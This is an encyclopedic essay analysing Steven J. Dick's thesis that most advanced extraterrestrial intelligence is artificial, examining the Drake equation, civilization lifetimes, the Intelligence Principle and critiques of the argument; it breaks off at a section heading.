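# Steven J. Dick's postbiological universe: the thesis that most advanced intelligence is artificial

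## Steven J. Dick and the idea of cosmic evolution

In his thesis of the postbiological universe, Steven J. Dick, an American astronomer and historian of science, argues that most intelligence beyond Earth, if any exists, is probably artificial. Civilizations much older than ours would have gone through a long cultural evolution, meaning change in knowledge, technology and behaviour that spreads through learning rather than genes. Dick thinks this process favours ever greater intelligence and so leads to machines.

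Dick (2003) gives the fullest statement of the thesis in a journal article, *Cultural evolution, the postbiological universe and SETI*, which NASA reprinted in 2009 as *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*. He defines a postbiological universe as one in which "the majority of intelligent life has evolved beyond flesh and blood ...". He adds that the share of civilizations that have made this change increases in proportion to L, the lifetime of a technological civilization.

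Dick's claim is narrower than the name "postbiological universe" suggests. Such a universe can still contain biological intelligence, such as human beings, and simple life can be common in it. Dick calls a universe with plenty of lower life forms the "weak biological universe", a view he associates with Peter Ward and Donald Brownlee's book *Rare Earth* (2000), and his thesis is compatible with it. He assumes no more about how often intelligence arises than the people who listen for alien radio signals do. He claims only that where it arises and lasts, culture will transform it. Popular accounts tend to leave out these limits. Universe Today's *Is Our Universe Ruled by Artificial Intelligence?* introduced Dick as someone who foresees a future universe in which every intelligence is artificial, but his claim is about the majority of intelligences in the present universe.

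In this definition, "majority" could refer to individual minds or to civilizations. Dick counts civilizations when he quantifies the claim, which is probably the wiser choice, since it is unclear how to count minds that can copy themselves.

Dick came to the idea largely as a historian. He studied astrophysics and then the history and philosophy of science at Indiana University, and worked at the US Naval Observatory from 1979 to 2003. His book *The Biological Universe* (1996) traced how twentieth-century scientists had judged the chances of life beyond Earth. He wrote the 2003 paper while still at the Observatory. Later that year he became NASA's chief historian and stayed in the post until 2009. In 2013 and 2014 he held a chair in astrobiology, the study of life in the universe, at the Library of Congress.

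### The three parts of cosmic evolution

Cosmic evolution is the history of the universe seen as one sequence of change. Dick and Lupisella (2009), in *Cosmos and Culture*, note that the idea became widely accepted only in the preceding fifty years. Cosmic evolution has three parts. The astronomical part produces galaxies, stars and planets, the biological part produces life and intelligence, and the cultural part begins once intelligent creatures learn from one another.

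How far cosmic evolution usually goes is an open question. Dick (2002) contrasted two answers in *Astrobiology and the Biological Universe*, the abstract of a talk to the American Astronomical Society. In a physical universe, cosmic evolution commonly stops at planets, stars and galaxies, while in a biological universe it routinely continues to life, mind and intelligence. He compared this choice to the one astronomers faced four centuries ago between an Earth-centred and a Sun-centred cosmos. He mentioned the postbiological universe only in the abstract's last sentence, as a possibility. It is a biological universe in which the third part of cosmic evolution runs for as long as the first two have.

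The word "evolution" does not mean quite the same thing in all three parts. Stars form and die, but they do not inherit traits and compete as organisms do. The astronomer Eric Chaisson, in his chapter of Dick and Lupisella's volume, looks for common ground in physics. He points to the energy that flows through galaxies, stars and living things, which allows pockets of order to grow while disorder increases around them. Dick does not need a unifying law, only the premise that culture changes fast wherever it exists. There is good evidence that it has done so on Earth. Dick and Lupisella point out that human beings are biologically much the same as they were 10,000 years ago, while their way of life has changed almost beyond recognition.

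The three parts of cosmic evolution also differ in how predictable they are. Dick grants that physical principles predict the development of stars and planets to some extent, that natural selection does not allow forecasts of biological evolution, and that hardly anyone tries to forecast human culture. This is a difficulty for his argument, because it rests on cultural evolution, which has the least theory behind it.

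### Where culture enters the Drake equation

The standard tool for thinking about the number of alien civilizations is the Drake equation. It takes its name from Frank Drake, the astronomer who in 1960 began the first modern radio search for extraterrestrial intelligence, an enterprise now known as SETI. The equation estimates N, the number of technological civilizations in the galaxy:

$$N = R_* \times f_p \times n_e \times f_l \times f_i \times f_c \times L$$

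Dick sorts the seven factors by the three parts of cosmic evolution.

| Factor | Meaning | Part of cosmic evolution |
|---|---|---|
| $R_*$ | Rate at which stars suitable for the development of intelligent life form | Astronomical |
| $f_p$ | Fraction of those stars with planetary systems | Astronomical |
| $n_e$ | Number of planets per system with an environment suitable for life | Astronomical |
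| $f_l$ | Fraction of suitable planets on which life appears | Biological |
| $f_i$ | Fraction of life-bearing planets on which intelligence emerges | Biological |
| $f_c$ | Fraction of planets with intelligent life that develop technological civilizations | Cultural |
| $L$ | Lifetime of a technological civilization | Cultural |

The first six factors of the Drake equation, multiplied, give the number of new technological civilizations per year. Multiplying that by L, their average lifetime in years, gives N, the number that exist at any one time. If about one civilization arises each year, N is roughly equal to L, so a factor that astronomers can say almost nothing about determines the result.

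Dick's diagram puts both of the last two factors under culture, though elsewhere in the paper he writes as if L were the only cultural one. He is mainly concerned with L, which he thinks astronomers have used too narrowly, as a duration for estimating the number of civilizations. A civilization that lasts a million years has that long to change, so a large L affects what civilizations are like as well as how many there are. Dick suggests that the prevalence of artificial intelligence could in turn affect how long civilizations last.

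### Older aliens, but still like us

People who search for extraterrestrial signals have long accepted that any civilization they find will probably be older than humanity. Joseph Shklovskii and Carl Sagan wrote along these lines in 1966, as did Drake in 1976. Dick complains that they pictured only a more advanced version of human intelligence, with more knowledge and perhaps more wisdom to pass on, and did not ask how so much time would change the minds themselves. He calls this "a failure of imagination", a phrase he borrows from the novelist Arthur C. Clarke.

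Dick understands why SETI scientists prefer to assume that extraterrestrials use instruments similar to ours, since they have to search with the instruments they have. In *The Postbiological Universe*, Dick (2006) adds that cultural evolution is poorly understood even on Earth and its results are unpredictable, which makes it difficult to build into an observing programme.

Dick (2008), in *Don't expect ET to be like us*, calls himself a fan of SETI. He was the official historian of NASA's SETI programme before Congress cancelled it in 1993. He disagrees with those who think almost fifty years without a signal is long enough, because astronomers have searched only a tiny part of the galaxy and a limited range of frequencies.

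Dick's complaint is somewhat too sweeping. Shklovskii and Sagan's book ended with a chapter on artificial intelligence and galactic civilizations, and a 1975 workshop on cultural evolution contributed to one of NASA's early SETI documents. Dick mentions both, and his main objection is that this early work had no effect on practice. That objection also needs qualifying, because a radio telescope can detect a machine's transmitter as readily as a biological creature's. If assuming that extraterrestrials are biological harms the search, it does so by affecting where researchers point the telescope and by leading them to expect that somebody out there wants to talk.

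### Stapledonian thinking and the Fermi paradox

Dick's remedy is to think about minds and societies across cosmic time, as the British philosopher Olaf Stapledon did in his novels *Last and First Men* (1930) and *Star Maker* (1937). He names this habit of thought after Stapledon. Dick observes that most people think in terms of a single lifetime, historians in thousands of years and geologists in billions. Astronomers cover the whole history of the universe, but most of them study only its physical contents, while biologists have not looked beyond the 3.8 billion years of life on Earth. Dick sets out these scales as follows.

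| Scale | Span |
|---|---|
| Human | 100 years |
| Historical | 10,000 years |
| Anthropological | 10 million years |
| Geological | 5 billion years |
| Astronomical | 14 billion years |
| Stapledonian | Biology and culture on the astronomical scale |

Stapledonian thinking means considering how life and culture might develop over astronomical time, on the scale of the universe's 14 billion years. Dick makes this one of two rules of method for his argument. The other is to treat cultural evolution as part of cosmic evolution and include it in the Drake equation. He defends Stapledonian thinking by saying that if biology and culture exist elsewhere, the one certain thing is that they will evolve. That is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish the direction in which they will evolve. For that, Dick relies on a separate premise, which he calls the Intelligence Principle, that the improvement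 of intelligence is the main driving force of culture.

The best practitioners of long-term thinking had been people who wanted to show that there are no aliens. The Fermi paradox goes back to the physicist Enrico Fermi in 1950. A civilization with space travel could colonize the galaxy in a few million years, and the galaxy is billions of years old, so if civilizations are common, some of them should have reached Earth long ago. Yet there is no sign of them. Michael Hart in 1975 and Frank Tipler in 1985 concluded that alien civilizations do not exist, and Tipler wanted to abandon all SETI programmes.

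Tipler reasoned that an advanced species would send out self-reproducing probes, with intelligence comparable to ours but under their makers' control, and that these would fill the galaxy. Because no probes are here, he concluded that no such species exists. Dick regards the argument as serious but not rigorous. If it has a flaw, and extraterrestrials are a natural outcome of cosmic evolution, then machines may have become the predominant form of intelligence, free of biological control, in the same time that Tipler expected the probes to take to reach Earth.

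Dick offers the postbiological universe as one solution to the Fermi paradox, arguing that biological psychology would no longer prevail in it. The urge to spread and settle may be a biological trait that machines lack. This solution is weak as it stands. Machines that tolerate vacuum and radiation would find interstellar travel easier than living creatures do, so their absence is, if anything, harder to explain, and a single expansionist line of machines would be enough to restore the paradox. Dick concedes that roaming probes might produce an AI version of it.

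### Predecessors and later statements

Dick credits the idea to Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway's *Intelligence in the Universe* (1966), Paul Davies's *Are We Alone?* (1995) and Seth Shostak's *Sharing the Universe* (1998). MacGowan and Ordway had gone furthest, discussing intelligent automata at length, but Shklovskii and Sagan's more exciting book came out the same year and overshadowed theirs. Dick thought these writers had only broached the subject. None had built the case on cultural evolution or carefully worked out what the idea would mean for SETI.

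Dick presented his own version on 26 April 2002 in Trenton, New Jersey, in a keynote speech at a SETI League symposium titled *SETI and the Post-Biological Universe*. Tough (2002) replied in the same proceedings with *Post-biological Implications for SETI*. He called the hypothesis bold and new and asked what would follow if it were true. The journal paper appeared in June 2003. In 2006 Dick gave the first Billingham Cutting Edge Lecture on the subject at the International Astronautical Congress in Valencia. In 2008 *Acta Astronautica* published a paper with the lecture's title, "The postbiological universe".

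Dick's confidence varies considerably between statements. In the 2003 paper, he described a postbiological universe as a real possibility, "perhaps amounting to probability". In his May 2008 essay for *New Scientist*, he wrote that it "seems inevitable", but a few paragraphs later he wrote that the argument lacks deductive rigour and that the possibility deserves serious study. The essay's second, more cautious statement fits his evidence much better.

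The two texts also differ on whether postbiologicals, Dick's word for the artificial intelligences themselves, are subject to cultural evolution. The essay lists as one of the scenario's assumptions that they are not. The 2003 paper took the opposite view, that they would go on evolving because nothing in the universe stays still, and that AI might turn out to be a passing stage. The earlier position is more consistent, because the thesis rests on the power of cultural evolution and it would be strange for that to stop once the machines arrive. But it also means that "artificial intelligence" may be a poor description of the oldest minds. The essay hints at this when it suggests that the idea's main weakness may be that it is not bold enough.

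The 2009 NASA volume *Cosmos and Culture* placed the thesis alongside other work on culture and the cosmos. Dick edited it with Mark Lupisella, an engineer and scientist at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Astrobiology had helped biology by looking beyond its single known example, and Dick and Lupisella wanted to do the same for the study of culture. They hoped that a broader science of cultural evolution would help guide the search for intelligent life. Lupisella's own chapter proposes that cosmos and culture evolve together and that this process gives rise to value in the universe. Davies and Shostak also contributed, and the anthropologist Kathryn Denning explained why studying cultural evolution is difficult and full of dangers even on one planet.

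Dick's chapter on the postbiological universe repeats his 2003 paper, so it adds no new evidence. The volume's introduction presents it as "one specific scenario" that follows from taking culture seriously. The editors chose not to dwell on definitions of culture, life or intelligence. That is reasonable for an exploratory collection, but it leaves a gap for Dick's thesis, which depends on what counts as more intelligence.

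Dick has since kept the idea but given it less prominence. His 2018 book *Astrobiology, Discovery, and Societal Impact* is mainly about how people would react to finding alien life, and he considers primitive life the likelier discovery. He still argues that evolution, both biological and cultural, is probably universal. In the pages on postbiological intelligence, he considers whether machines could be conscious, a question the 2003 paper had not addressed. He discusses John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment meant to show that a computer can manipulate symbols without understanding them, and the work of the philosophers Susan Schneider and Nick Bostrom. The Intelligence Principle returns in the last chapter, "Summary and Conclusions: At Home in the Biological (or Postbiological) Universe". In 2020 more than forty of his papers were published together as *Space, Time, and Aliens*,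 with his commentary on how the questions in them had fared.

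## The argument from the age and lifetime of civilizations

In his 2003 paper, Dick builds the case for a postbiological universe on three premises:

1. The maximum age of an extraterrestrial civilization, which he calls A, is several billion years.
2. The lifetime of a technological civilization, L, is more than 100 years and probably much larger.
3. In the long run, cultural evolution overtakes biological evolution, and it would have produced something far beyond biological intelligence.

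The age of civilizations, A, depends on how long ago the first ones could have appeared, and their lifetime, L, on how long they survive. A galaxy could be old enough to contain billion-year-old civilizations and still have none, because none survives that long. Even if A and L are both large, they show only that civilizations have had time to become machines. The conclusion that they did so requires the third premise, which rests on the Intelligence Principle.

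### The maximum age of a civilization

Dick starts from the age of the universe, which NASA's Wilkinson Microwave Anisotropy Probe had just measured at 13.7 billion years, to within one percent. The first stars formed about 200 million years after the Big Bang, but they were hundreds of times as massive as the Sun and soon burned out. Dick assumes that the oldest Sun-like stars formed about 12.5 billion years ago. By then, earlier stars had made and scattered enough heavy elements for rocky planets to form. If intelligence then took five billion years to evolve, roughly as long as it took on Earth, the first intelligent beings appeared about 7.5 billion years ago.

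He gives a later date for our galaxy, four to five billion years ago, because its oldest stars are 10 to 11 billion years old. Subtracting five billion years from that age would give five to six billion, and he does not explain the difference. He may be allowing another billion years for heavy elements to build up. The galactic date is more relevant because the Drake equation counts civilizations in the galaxy.

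Dick compares his dates with three other estimates. The astronomer Ray Norris calculated a median age of 1.7 billion years for extraterrestrial civilizations. The astrophysicist Mario Livio used the period when stars produced carbon fastest to argue that the first civilizations would have emerged about 3.7 billion years ago, when the universe was about 10 billion years old. Nikolai Kardashev, a Soviet and Russian pioneer of SETI, derived an age of six to eight billion years from cosmological models. Dick concludes that the age of these civilizations, A, lies between 1.7 and 8 billion years, and that an error of a billion years would not affect his argument.

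The lower end of Dick's range for A is a mistake, because it uses Norris's median age and A is a maximum age. Without that figure, the range begins at Livio's 3.7 billion years, which helps Dick's argument. The median is also more relevant to his thesis than a maximum, because a claim about most civilizations depends on typical ages. But Norris assumed that civilizations last until their stars die, so his median isn't independent evidence that they grow old.

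The five billion years for intelligence is the least secure number in the calculation, since it comes from a single planet. In September 2026 Chris Doughty of Northern Arizona University and his colleagues published a study hypothesizing that evolution proceeds in proportion to the total carbon that photosynthesis has fixed on a planet, rather than to time. According to The NAU Review's *Is a nearby advanced alien civilization out there waiting to pounce* (2026), the university's own account, life on Earth fixed about 2.4 × 10²⁵ grams of carbon before efficient land plants evolved and another 7 × 10²⁵ grams before humans evolved. TRAPPIST-1e, a planet 40 light years away, is several billion years older than Earth, but the researchers estimate that it would have fixed only 21 percent of Earth's total because its star is dim and lights only one side of it. Any life there may still be microbial.

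The researchers applied the method to 29 nearby planets. *Older Alien Worlds Might Still Be Stuck in the Slime Age* (Tomaswick, 2026) reports that two of them, K2-3d and GJ 1061c, passed Earth's total, the latter by only three percent. The abstract of an earlier dataset from the project, *Calculating potential cumulative carbon fixed and evolutionary stage for Earthlike planets* (2024), listed only one planet above Earth, so the results are sensitive to the assumptions. Tomaswick also points out that most palaeontologists see the great evolutionary transitions as sudden breakthroughs, which a steadily rising carbon total might not predict.

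Even if the hypothesis is right, it has little effect on A. Many of the planets most likely to have life orbit red dwarfs, while Dick's dating uses Sun-like stars. A maximum also depends on the planets where intelligence evolves fastest, and on this hypothesis a warm, wet world could produce intelligence sooner than Earth did. The study does undermine the assumption that an old planet has an advanced civilization, since there may be far fewer old civilizations than old planets.

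### The lifetime of a civilization

L is much harder to estimate. Carl Sagan and Frank Drake usually assumed about a million years, and Dick notes that even some pessimists allowed 10,000. Humanity is the only known example and has had radio for about a century, so the evidence shows only that L can reach 100 years. Beyond that, estimates depend on how optimistic the estimator is. Joseph Shklovskii, Sagan's co-author, became a pessimist late in life, partly because of political events in the Soviet Union. Shermer, in *Are We Alone in the Cosmos?*, quotes the SETI astronomer Seth Shostak as saying that the imprecision of the equation's other factors "pales in comparison to our ignorance of L".

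Some people argue that L can be at most a few thousand years, because civilizations on Earth have repeatedly risen and fallen. Dick replies that the relevant lifetime is that of civilization as a whole, which has survived five thousand years of such collapses. He also thinks it too pessimistic to expect a nuclear war to end it, because some part of the world would probably survive well enough that technology would not have to start over.

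He takes natural catastrophes more seriously and cites these estimates of how often they occur:

| Event | Typical interval |
|---|---|
| Comet or asteroid impact that could bring down civilization | 300,000 years |
| Gamma-ray burst with some biological effect on Earth | about 10 million years |
| Mass extinction like the one that killed the dinosaurs | tens of millions of years |

Norris argued that supernovae and gamma-ray bursts should wipe out all life on a planet about every 200 million years, but Dick answers that this hasn't happened on Earth. He concludes that L lies between 100 years and tens of millions of years if civilizations cannot overcome such disasters. If they can, or if a self-sufficient part of them moves into space, L could approach A.

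Dick's upper figure of tens of millions of years is too high by his own numbers, since an impact that could end civilization comes every 300,000 years. This hardly matters for the thesis, which needs civilizations to last only about a thousand years, because the chance of such an impact in any given thousand years is about a third of one percent. The dangers that could make Dick's second premise false are the ones civilizations create for themselves.

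To judge the risk of catastrophe, Dick relies mainly on a 1996 survey by the philosopher John Leslie. Leslie gave civilization a 70 percent chance of lasting five more centuries and thought that if it did, it might last millions of years. The 70 percent figure is an expert's judgment, and it covers less than the nine more centuries humanity needs to reach a thousand years of radio technology. If the risk per year stayed constant, the chance of lasting those nine centuries would be only about 53 percent. Leslie's optimism about the longer term depends on the risk falling.

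In his *Cosmos and Culture* chapter, *The Value of "L" and the Cosmic Bottleneck*, Shostak (2009) gives a reason why a civilization's risk of extinction might fall over time. As Dick and Lupisella summarize it, intelligent species may pass through a short period in which they could destroy themselves, then survive for a very long time once they have spread through space, because no single disaster could reach all of them. If so, the average lifetime, L, may describe hardly any real civilization, since most either die within a few centuries or last far longer. Shostak thinks that even an estimate of L uncertain by a factor of ten or a hundred would be useful, both to people who search for signals and to anyone who wonders how long our own culture will last.

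A recent attempt to put numbers on the bottleneck is less encouraging. Alfano (2026), in *When Communication Enables Catastrophe*, estimates the annual risk of nuclear war, λ, from recorded close calls:

$$\lambda = \frac{N}{\alpha T} \times p_{esc}$$

Historians know of seven incidents between 1950 and 1991 that could have led to nuclear war. If these are about half of all such incidents, and 1.1 percent of incidents lead to war, the risk of war is about 0.4 percent a year. Allowing for uncertainty in these inputs, Alfano's moderate scenario gives a median survival of 161 years after a civilization acquires nuclear weapons, with a 90 percent interval from 11 to 2,181 years.

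If the risk stayed at the level that gives this median, only about one civilization in 74 would last a thousand years. Alfano gives good reasons not to take the figure as a forecast. It is based on only eight incidents, so the assumptions largely determine the result. It also describes Cold War conditions, with missiles on high alert, and the estimated risk after 1991 is three to ten times lower. At a fifth of the Cold War risk, about four civilizations in ten would last a thousand years. The calculation also assumes that every nuclear war ends detectable technology, which Dick disputes. If only half of such wars did, the median survival time would double.

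Michael Wong and Stuart Bartlett proposed a different limit on L. In their model, civilizations grow so fast that crises arrive at ever shorter intervals, until there is no time to solve the next one. Almost all civilizations then either collapse or change course and settle for minimal growth. The reply *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained* argues that the model underestimates the chance that civilizations keep growing, with periods of reorganization. The minimal-growth outcome matters more for Dick's thesis than collapse does, because a civilization that gives up growth might last a very long time without ever trying to increase its intelligence. A large L would therefore not guarantee machines.

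### From lifetimes to machines

Dick accepts that biological evolution would take millions of years to carry a species far beyond human intelligence, but he thinks cultural evolution needs only thousands of years, or even hundreds. He divides civilizations by their lifetime, L, as follows.

| L | Stage of cultural evolution | What this stage includes |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 years | Biological | Flesh-and-blood intelligence |
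| 100 to 1,000 years | Hybrid of machine and biology | Cyborgs and genetically engineered beings |
| Over 1,000 years | Postbiological | Advanced artificial intelligence |

Dick counts L here from the start of the computer age, which on Earth nearly coincided with the start of radio communication. The boundaries come from forecasts about Earth, and he is not strict about them. In some places he allows "a few thousand years" for a civilization to become postbiological, but elsewhere he says that one with an L above 1,000 years will "almost certainly" have done so.

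The table also shows that his second premise is too weak as he states it. An L of just over 100 years gives only hybrids, so the argument depends on the words "probably much larger". The table also confuses lifetime with age, and Dick himself calls L "the age of the civilization" at one point. A civilization that will last a million years is still biological in its first century, so its stage depends on how old it is now. What most civilizations are like at present therefore depends on how much of their lives they spend in each stage.

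### One biological civilization in a million

Dick roughly estimates that only one civilization in a million is biological. He reasons that the biological stage of a technological civilization lasts about a thousand years, while intelligence has had about a billion years to develop, a ratio of one to a million.

A simple formula, which is an illustration and does not appear in Dick's paper, brings out what he assumes. Suppose that new civilizations form at a steady rate and that each spends a time $t_B$ in a biological phase. A fraction s of them then go on to a lasting machine phase of length $t_P$, and the rest die out. The number of civilizations in each phase at any moment is proportional to how many enter it and how long they stay, so

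$$\text{biological share} = \frac{t_B}{t_B + s \times t_P}$$

With $t_B$ = 1,000 years and $t_P$ = 1 billion years, the results are as follows.

| Fraction that reach a lasting machine phase (s) | Biological share of civilizations |
|---|---|
| 1 | One in a million |
| 1/1,000 | About one in a thousand |
| 1/1,000,000 | One half |

Dick's figure therefore requires every civilization to become a machine civilization and last a billion years. That is hard to believe, and he offers no evidence for it. His claim that machines are the majority needs much weaker assumptions. Machine civilizations outnumber biological ones whenever s × $t_P$ is greater than $t_B$. With these lifetimes, that requires only that more than one civilization in a million makes the change and lasts. Even the bleak Cold War estimate meets this condition. If one civilization in 74 survives its first thousand years and all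 of these become lasting machine civilizations, the biological share is about one in 13,500.

One weakness of the formula is that it assumes no civilization stays biological for long. If one in ten of the civilizations that last a billion years kept its biological form, about a tenth of all civilizations would be biological, a hundred thousand times Dick's figure. If half did, machine civilizations would not be a majority. A long L increases the number of whichever kind of civilization tends to survive, but we can't infer which kind that is from age and lifetime alone.

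### A simulation with the Drake equation

*Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (De Visscher, 2020) examined the same question but included far more of the uncertainty. De Visscher, a chemical engineer at Concordia University in Montreal, applied the Drake equation separately to biological and artificial intelligence, using a computer to draw each factor at random from a wide range at least 100,000 times. The calculation for artificial intelligence had an extra step, since a biological species must first develop it. De Visscher made this step as selective as the one from intelligence to interstellar communication, which had a probability between 0.01 and 1 in the simulation.

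In the base case, the median lifetime was 1,000 years for biological civilizations and a million years for artificial ones. In a second scenario, both medians were a million years. In a third, the median was 1,000 years for biological civilizations and 100 million years for artificial ones. The results for the Milky Way were as follows.

| Scenario | Median number, biological | Median number, artificial | Biology dominates | AI dominates | Neither present |
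|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 0.46 | 0.68 | 15.7% | 48.2% | 36.1% |
| Long-lived biology | 68 | 0.68 | 29.1% | 48.0% | 22.9% |
| Long-lived AI | 0.46 | 103 | 3.4% | 75.0% | 21.6% |

De Visscher concludes that artificial intelligence is the likelier form in every case, largely because of how domination is defined. Artificial intelligence dominates a simulated galaxy whenever its expected number there exceeds one, however many biological civilizations there are, so biology dominates only where artificial intelligence is absent. In the second scenario, biological civilizations are about a hundred times as numerous by the medians, yet the chance that AI dominates barely changes, because that 48 percent is the chance that the galaxy has any artificial intelligence at all.

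De Visscher defends the rule by arguing that artificial intelligence would travel in long, fast jumps and then fill in the space between, soon spreading everywhere while biological life remained sparse. This assumption about expansion may be true, but the Drake equation provides no support for it. Dick quantifies his claim by counting civilizations, and on that measure the medians give a rough tie in the base case, a large biological majority in the second scenario and a large artificial majority in the third. The outcome depends on the lifetimes assumed. The results differ so much from one in a million partly because De Visscher lets some biological civilizations last up to ten billion years.

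The simulation also assumes that life is not extremely rare. When De Visscher made life extremely rare, about 95 percent of the simulated galaxies were empty, artificial intelligence dominated 3.5 percent, and biology dominated 1.5 percent.

### The strength of the conclusion

Friederich and Wenmackers (2023), in *The future of intelligence in the Universe*, warn against confidence in this area. They criticize the economist Robin Hanson and his colleagues for arguing that rapidly expanding civilizations will soon, by cosmic standards, dominate the universe and visibly transform it. Hanson's group thought this would explain why humanity appeared so early in cosmic history. Friederich and Wenmackers reply that the reasoning fails for much the same reasons as the Doomsday argument, which tries to infer how soon humanity will end from our place in the sequence of all humans. They add that civilizations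 might expand without drastically changing the space they occupy, perhaps for strategic reasons.

Dick does not use Hanson's argument, so the criticism doesn't refute him. But the paper starts from evidence that the universe's habitable era has only just begun, which is relevant to A. If civilizations are forming faster now than they used to, young ones make up a larger share of the total than they would at a steady rate. With a gap of a thousand years against a billion, this would probably reduce the machine majority without removing it.

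Dick's confidently worded 2008 essay leaves out a condition from his 2003 paper, which says that a postbiological universe is likely if technological civilizations typically last more than 1,000 years. He was more cautious when he did not assume this condition, which is reasonable because nobody knows whether it holds. But the 2003 paper also states flatly that the universe will be postbiological, and it gives the one-in-a-million figure without that condition.

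In 2008 Dick argued from the greater age of alien civilizations and from the Intelligence Principle, and did not discuss how long civilizations last (L). His list of objections includes the assumption of long-term cultural progress, but not nuclear war or any other way for a civilization to end. The essay does not make L any less uncertain than it was in 2003, so his argument supports the earlier, conditional wording.

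## The Intelligence Principle and humanity's machine future

Dick thinks few long-lived civilizations would stay biological, though in principle one could do so for a billion years. He bases this on what he calls the Intelligence Principle. He claims that keeping, improving and passing on knowledge and intelligence is "the central driving force" of cultural evolution, and he predicts that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved".

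The forecast could hold even if the claim about what drives culture is wrong. If war and greed accounted for most cultural change and nobody valued intelligence for its own sake, armies and companies would still want cleverer machines than their rivals have. Dick's thesis depends only on the forecast. The claim about culture is hard to defend, and the first objection Dick listed in 2008 was to it. In the summary of his 2003 paper he had already softened the claim to "a central driving force", though he went back to "the" in later statements.

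Dick treats the principle as a working assumption about which trend to follow, not as a finding. He wrote in 2006 that culture evolves in many directions and that he adopts the principle "in sorting priorities".

A weakness of the forecast is that it sets no time limit. If a society declines to improve its intelligence for five centuries, Dick can still reply that it will do so later. A blog post titled *Transhumanism and the 'Intelligence Principle'* (2009) treats the forecast as the crux of the principle and adds a condition that Dick leaves out: people develop a technology if it is feasible and they see a need for it. This condition makes the forecast more believable for humans but harder to apply to extraterrestrials, since nobody knows what they need.

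### Knowledge in societies and intelligence in species

Dick applies the principle at two levels. In everyday life, individuals, groups and societies try to gain an advantage by knowing more, through better education, information and technology. At the species level, his main concern, intelligence depends on the size and structure of the brain.

Dick supports the principle with an argument from natural selection. Larger brains and greater intelligence allowed *Homo sapiens* to outcompete other hominids and dominate the planet, and he expects the same to hold in cultural evolution. A society that fails to raise its intelligence will end up with inferior knowledge and may lose to its competitors, including AI. Any society that can raise its intelligence would therefore do so, or decline to "at its own peril". Dick leaves open which Darwinian theory would explain this. One candidate is group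 selection, in which groups compete and the more successful ones spread.

There is good evidence that cultural evolution increases knowledge, but little that it increases intelligence. Dick himself says the capacity of the human brain has not changed in 100,000 years. That same brain produced the burst of human culture between 60,000 and 30,000 years ago, and later farming, writing and science, so knowledge on Earth has so far grown without any increase in intelligence. Dick could answer that people had no means of improving their brains, which is largely true, but then history does not test his forecast at all.

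Eugenics may be the nearest thing to a test of the Intelligence Principle. *Cosmic Humanity* (Dick, 2000) describes Olaf Stapledon's 1948 proposal to use it to develop new human races suited to other planets. Most societies have since rejected eugenics, largely on moral grounds. It is doubtful that eugenics would have raised intelligence, but its rejection shows that people can turn against a programme of human improvement.

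Intelligence can give an advantage without being the central drive. Sharp eyesight helps a hawk, but it is not the central drive of bird evolution. Selection favours whatever spreads, which in human cultures has often been large families or a religion that wins converts.

The peril Dick describes also depends on rivals, because a society that declines to build a superior intelligence is in danger only if someone else builds one. If every society declined, none would be worse off. Dick treats the outcome as a result of evolution, but it depends at least partly on whether rivals can make an agreement and keep it. Such agreements can last for decades. It is much more doubtful that one could last for a thousand years when anyone who cheats would gain an advantage, so Dick's argument looks stronger on that time scale.

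### A direction without a theory

Dick looked to the social sciences for a theory of cultural evolution and found two broad kinds of model. In Spencerian models, named after the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer, societies advance through definite stages from simple to complex and from lower to higher. In Darwinian models, culture changes through processes like those of biological evolution, with no particular direction.

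Most social scientists consider the Spencerian models too simple. Darwinian ones have multiplied since the 1970s and remain controversial. Dick regards the "dual inheritance" theory of Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1985) as one of the more sophisticated. It uses the mathematics of population genetics to model how culture spreads alongside genes, but Boyd and Richerson concede that it cannot yet make quantitative predictions. Richard Dawkins's proposal that ideas, or "memes", evolve as genes do led to the field of memetics, which even its enthusiasts admit is far from a real science. Dick concludes that no widely accepted theory of cultural evolution exists, and that even a good one would probably not predict the future of our own culture, much less an alien one.

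Dick calls the Intelligence Principle a hybrid of the two kinds of model. He gives culture a direction, as Spencer did, in this case towards greater intelligence, but follows the Darwinians in having no fixed stages. He thinks a direction is legitimate here because minds, which have goals, govern the process.

The theologian Ted Peters objects that views of this kind read a direction into evolution. The objection is strong for biological evolution, since natural selection has no aim and most lineages have not become more intelligent. Dick has a better answer for culture, because people do pursue aims, but they don't necessarily share the same one. For example, speakers changed the English language while trying to say something, without aiming to produce modern English. Culture would move steadily towards intelligence only if most people wanted that, or if competition rewarded it regardless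 of what they wanted. Dick has no evidence that most people want it, so he has to rely on competition.

In 2008 Dick acknowledged that he also assumed cultural evolution makes progress over the long term. Exceptions would include a civilization that settled for minimal growth, as in Wong and Bartlett's model, or one that lost its technology every few thousand years and had to rebuild it.

The principle has attracted little follow-up. Webb (2023), in *Exploring an extention of Dick's "intelligence principle"*, argues that recent technological developments justify extending it slightly. Stephen Webb, a physicist known for a book on solutions to the Fermi paradox, is far less confident than Dick that extraterrestrial intelligence exists. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 258*, he says he would bet that humanity is alone. He asks why creatures that share only prebiotic chemistry with us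 should make tools, plan ahead and use complex grammar, when other animals on Earth live well without doing so.

That doubt is mainly about how often intelligence arises, but it also applies to motives. The wish for ever more intelligence may be unique to humans, or even to some human societies. Dick's principle requires that wish, or competition with the same effect, on most worlds where a civilization lasts.

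### Why intelligence would mean machines

Without a theory, Dick extrapolates from current trends in genetic engineering, biotechnology, nanotechnology, space travel and AI. He thinks AI may dominate because the other fields serve it. Biotechnology is a step towards AI, nanotechnology will help to build it, and space travel will spread it. Genetic engineering could also raise intelligence, but the structure of the human brain limits how far. A machine can also pass on everything it knows to the successor it builds, whereas every human child has to learn from the beginning.

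This last advantage is real and probably large. The ranking of the fields is less convincing, because it presupposes the principle. Someone who thought expansion was the main drive of culture could reverse the ranking and describe AI as a tool for space travel.

Dick admits that nobody a thousand years ago could have predicted space travel or genetic engineering, because the underlying concepts did not exist. The next thousand years will probably bring concepts we have no inkling of. He still expects AI to be a predominant factor in the year 3001, unless human thought changes as much as it did with the origins of Western science. Western science arose within the last thousand years, so a forecast for the next thousand should leave considerable room for a similar change.

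### Forecasts for Earth

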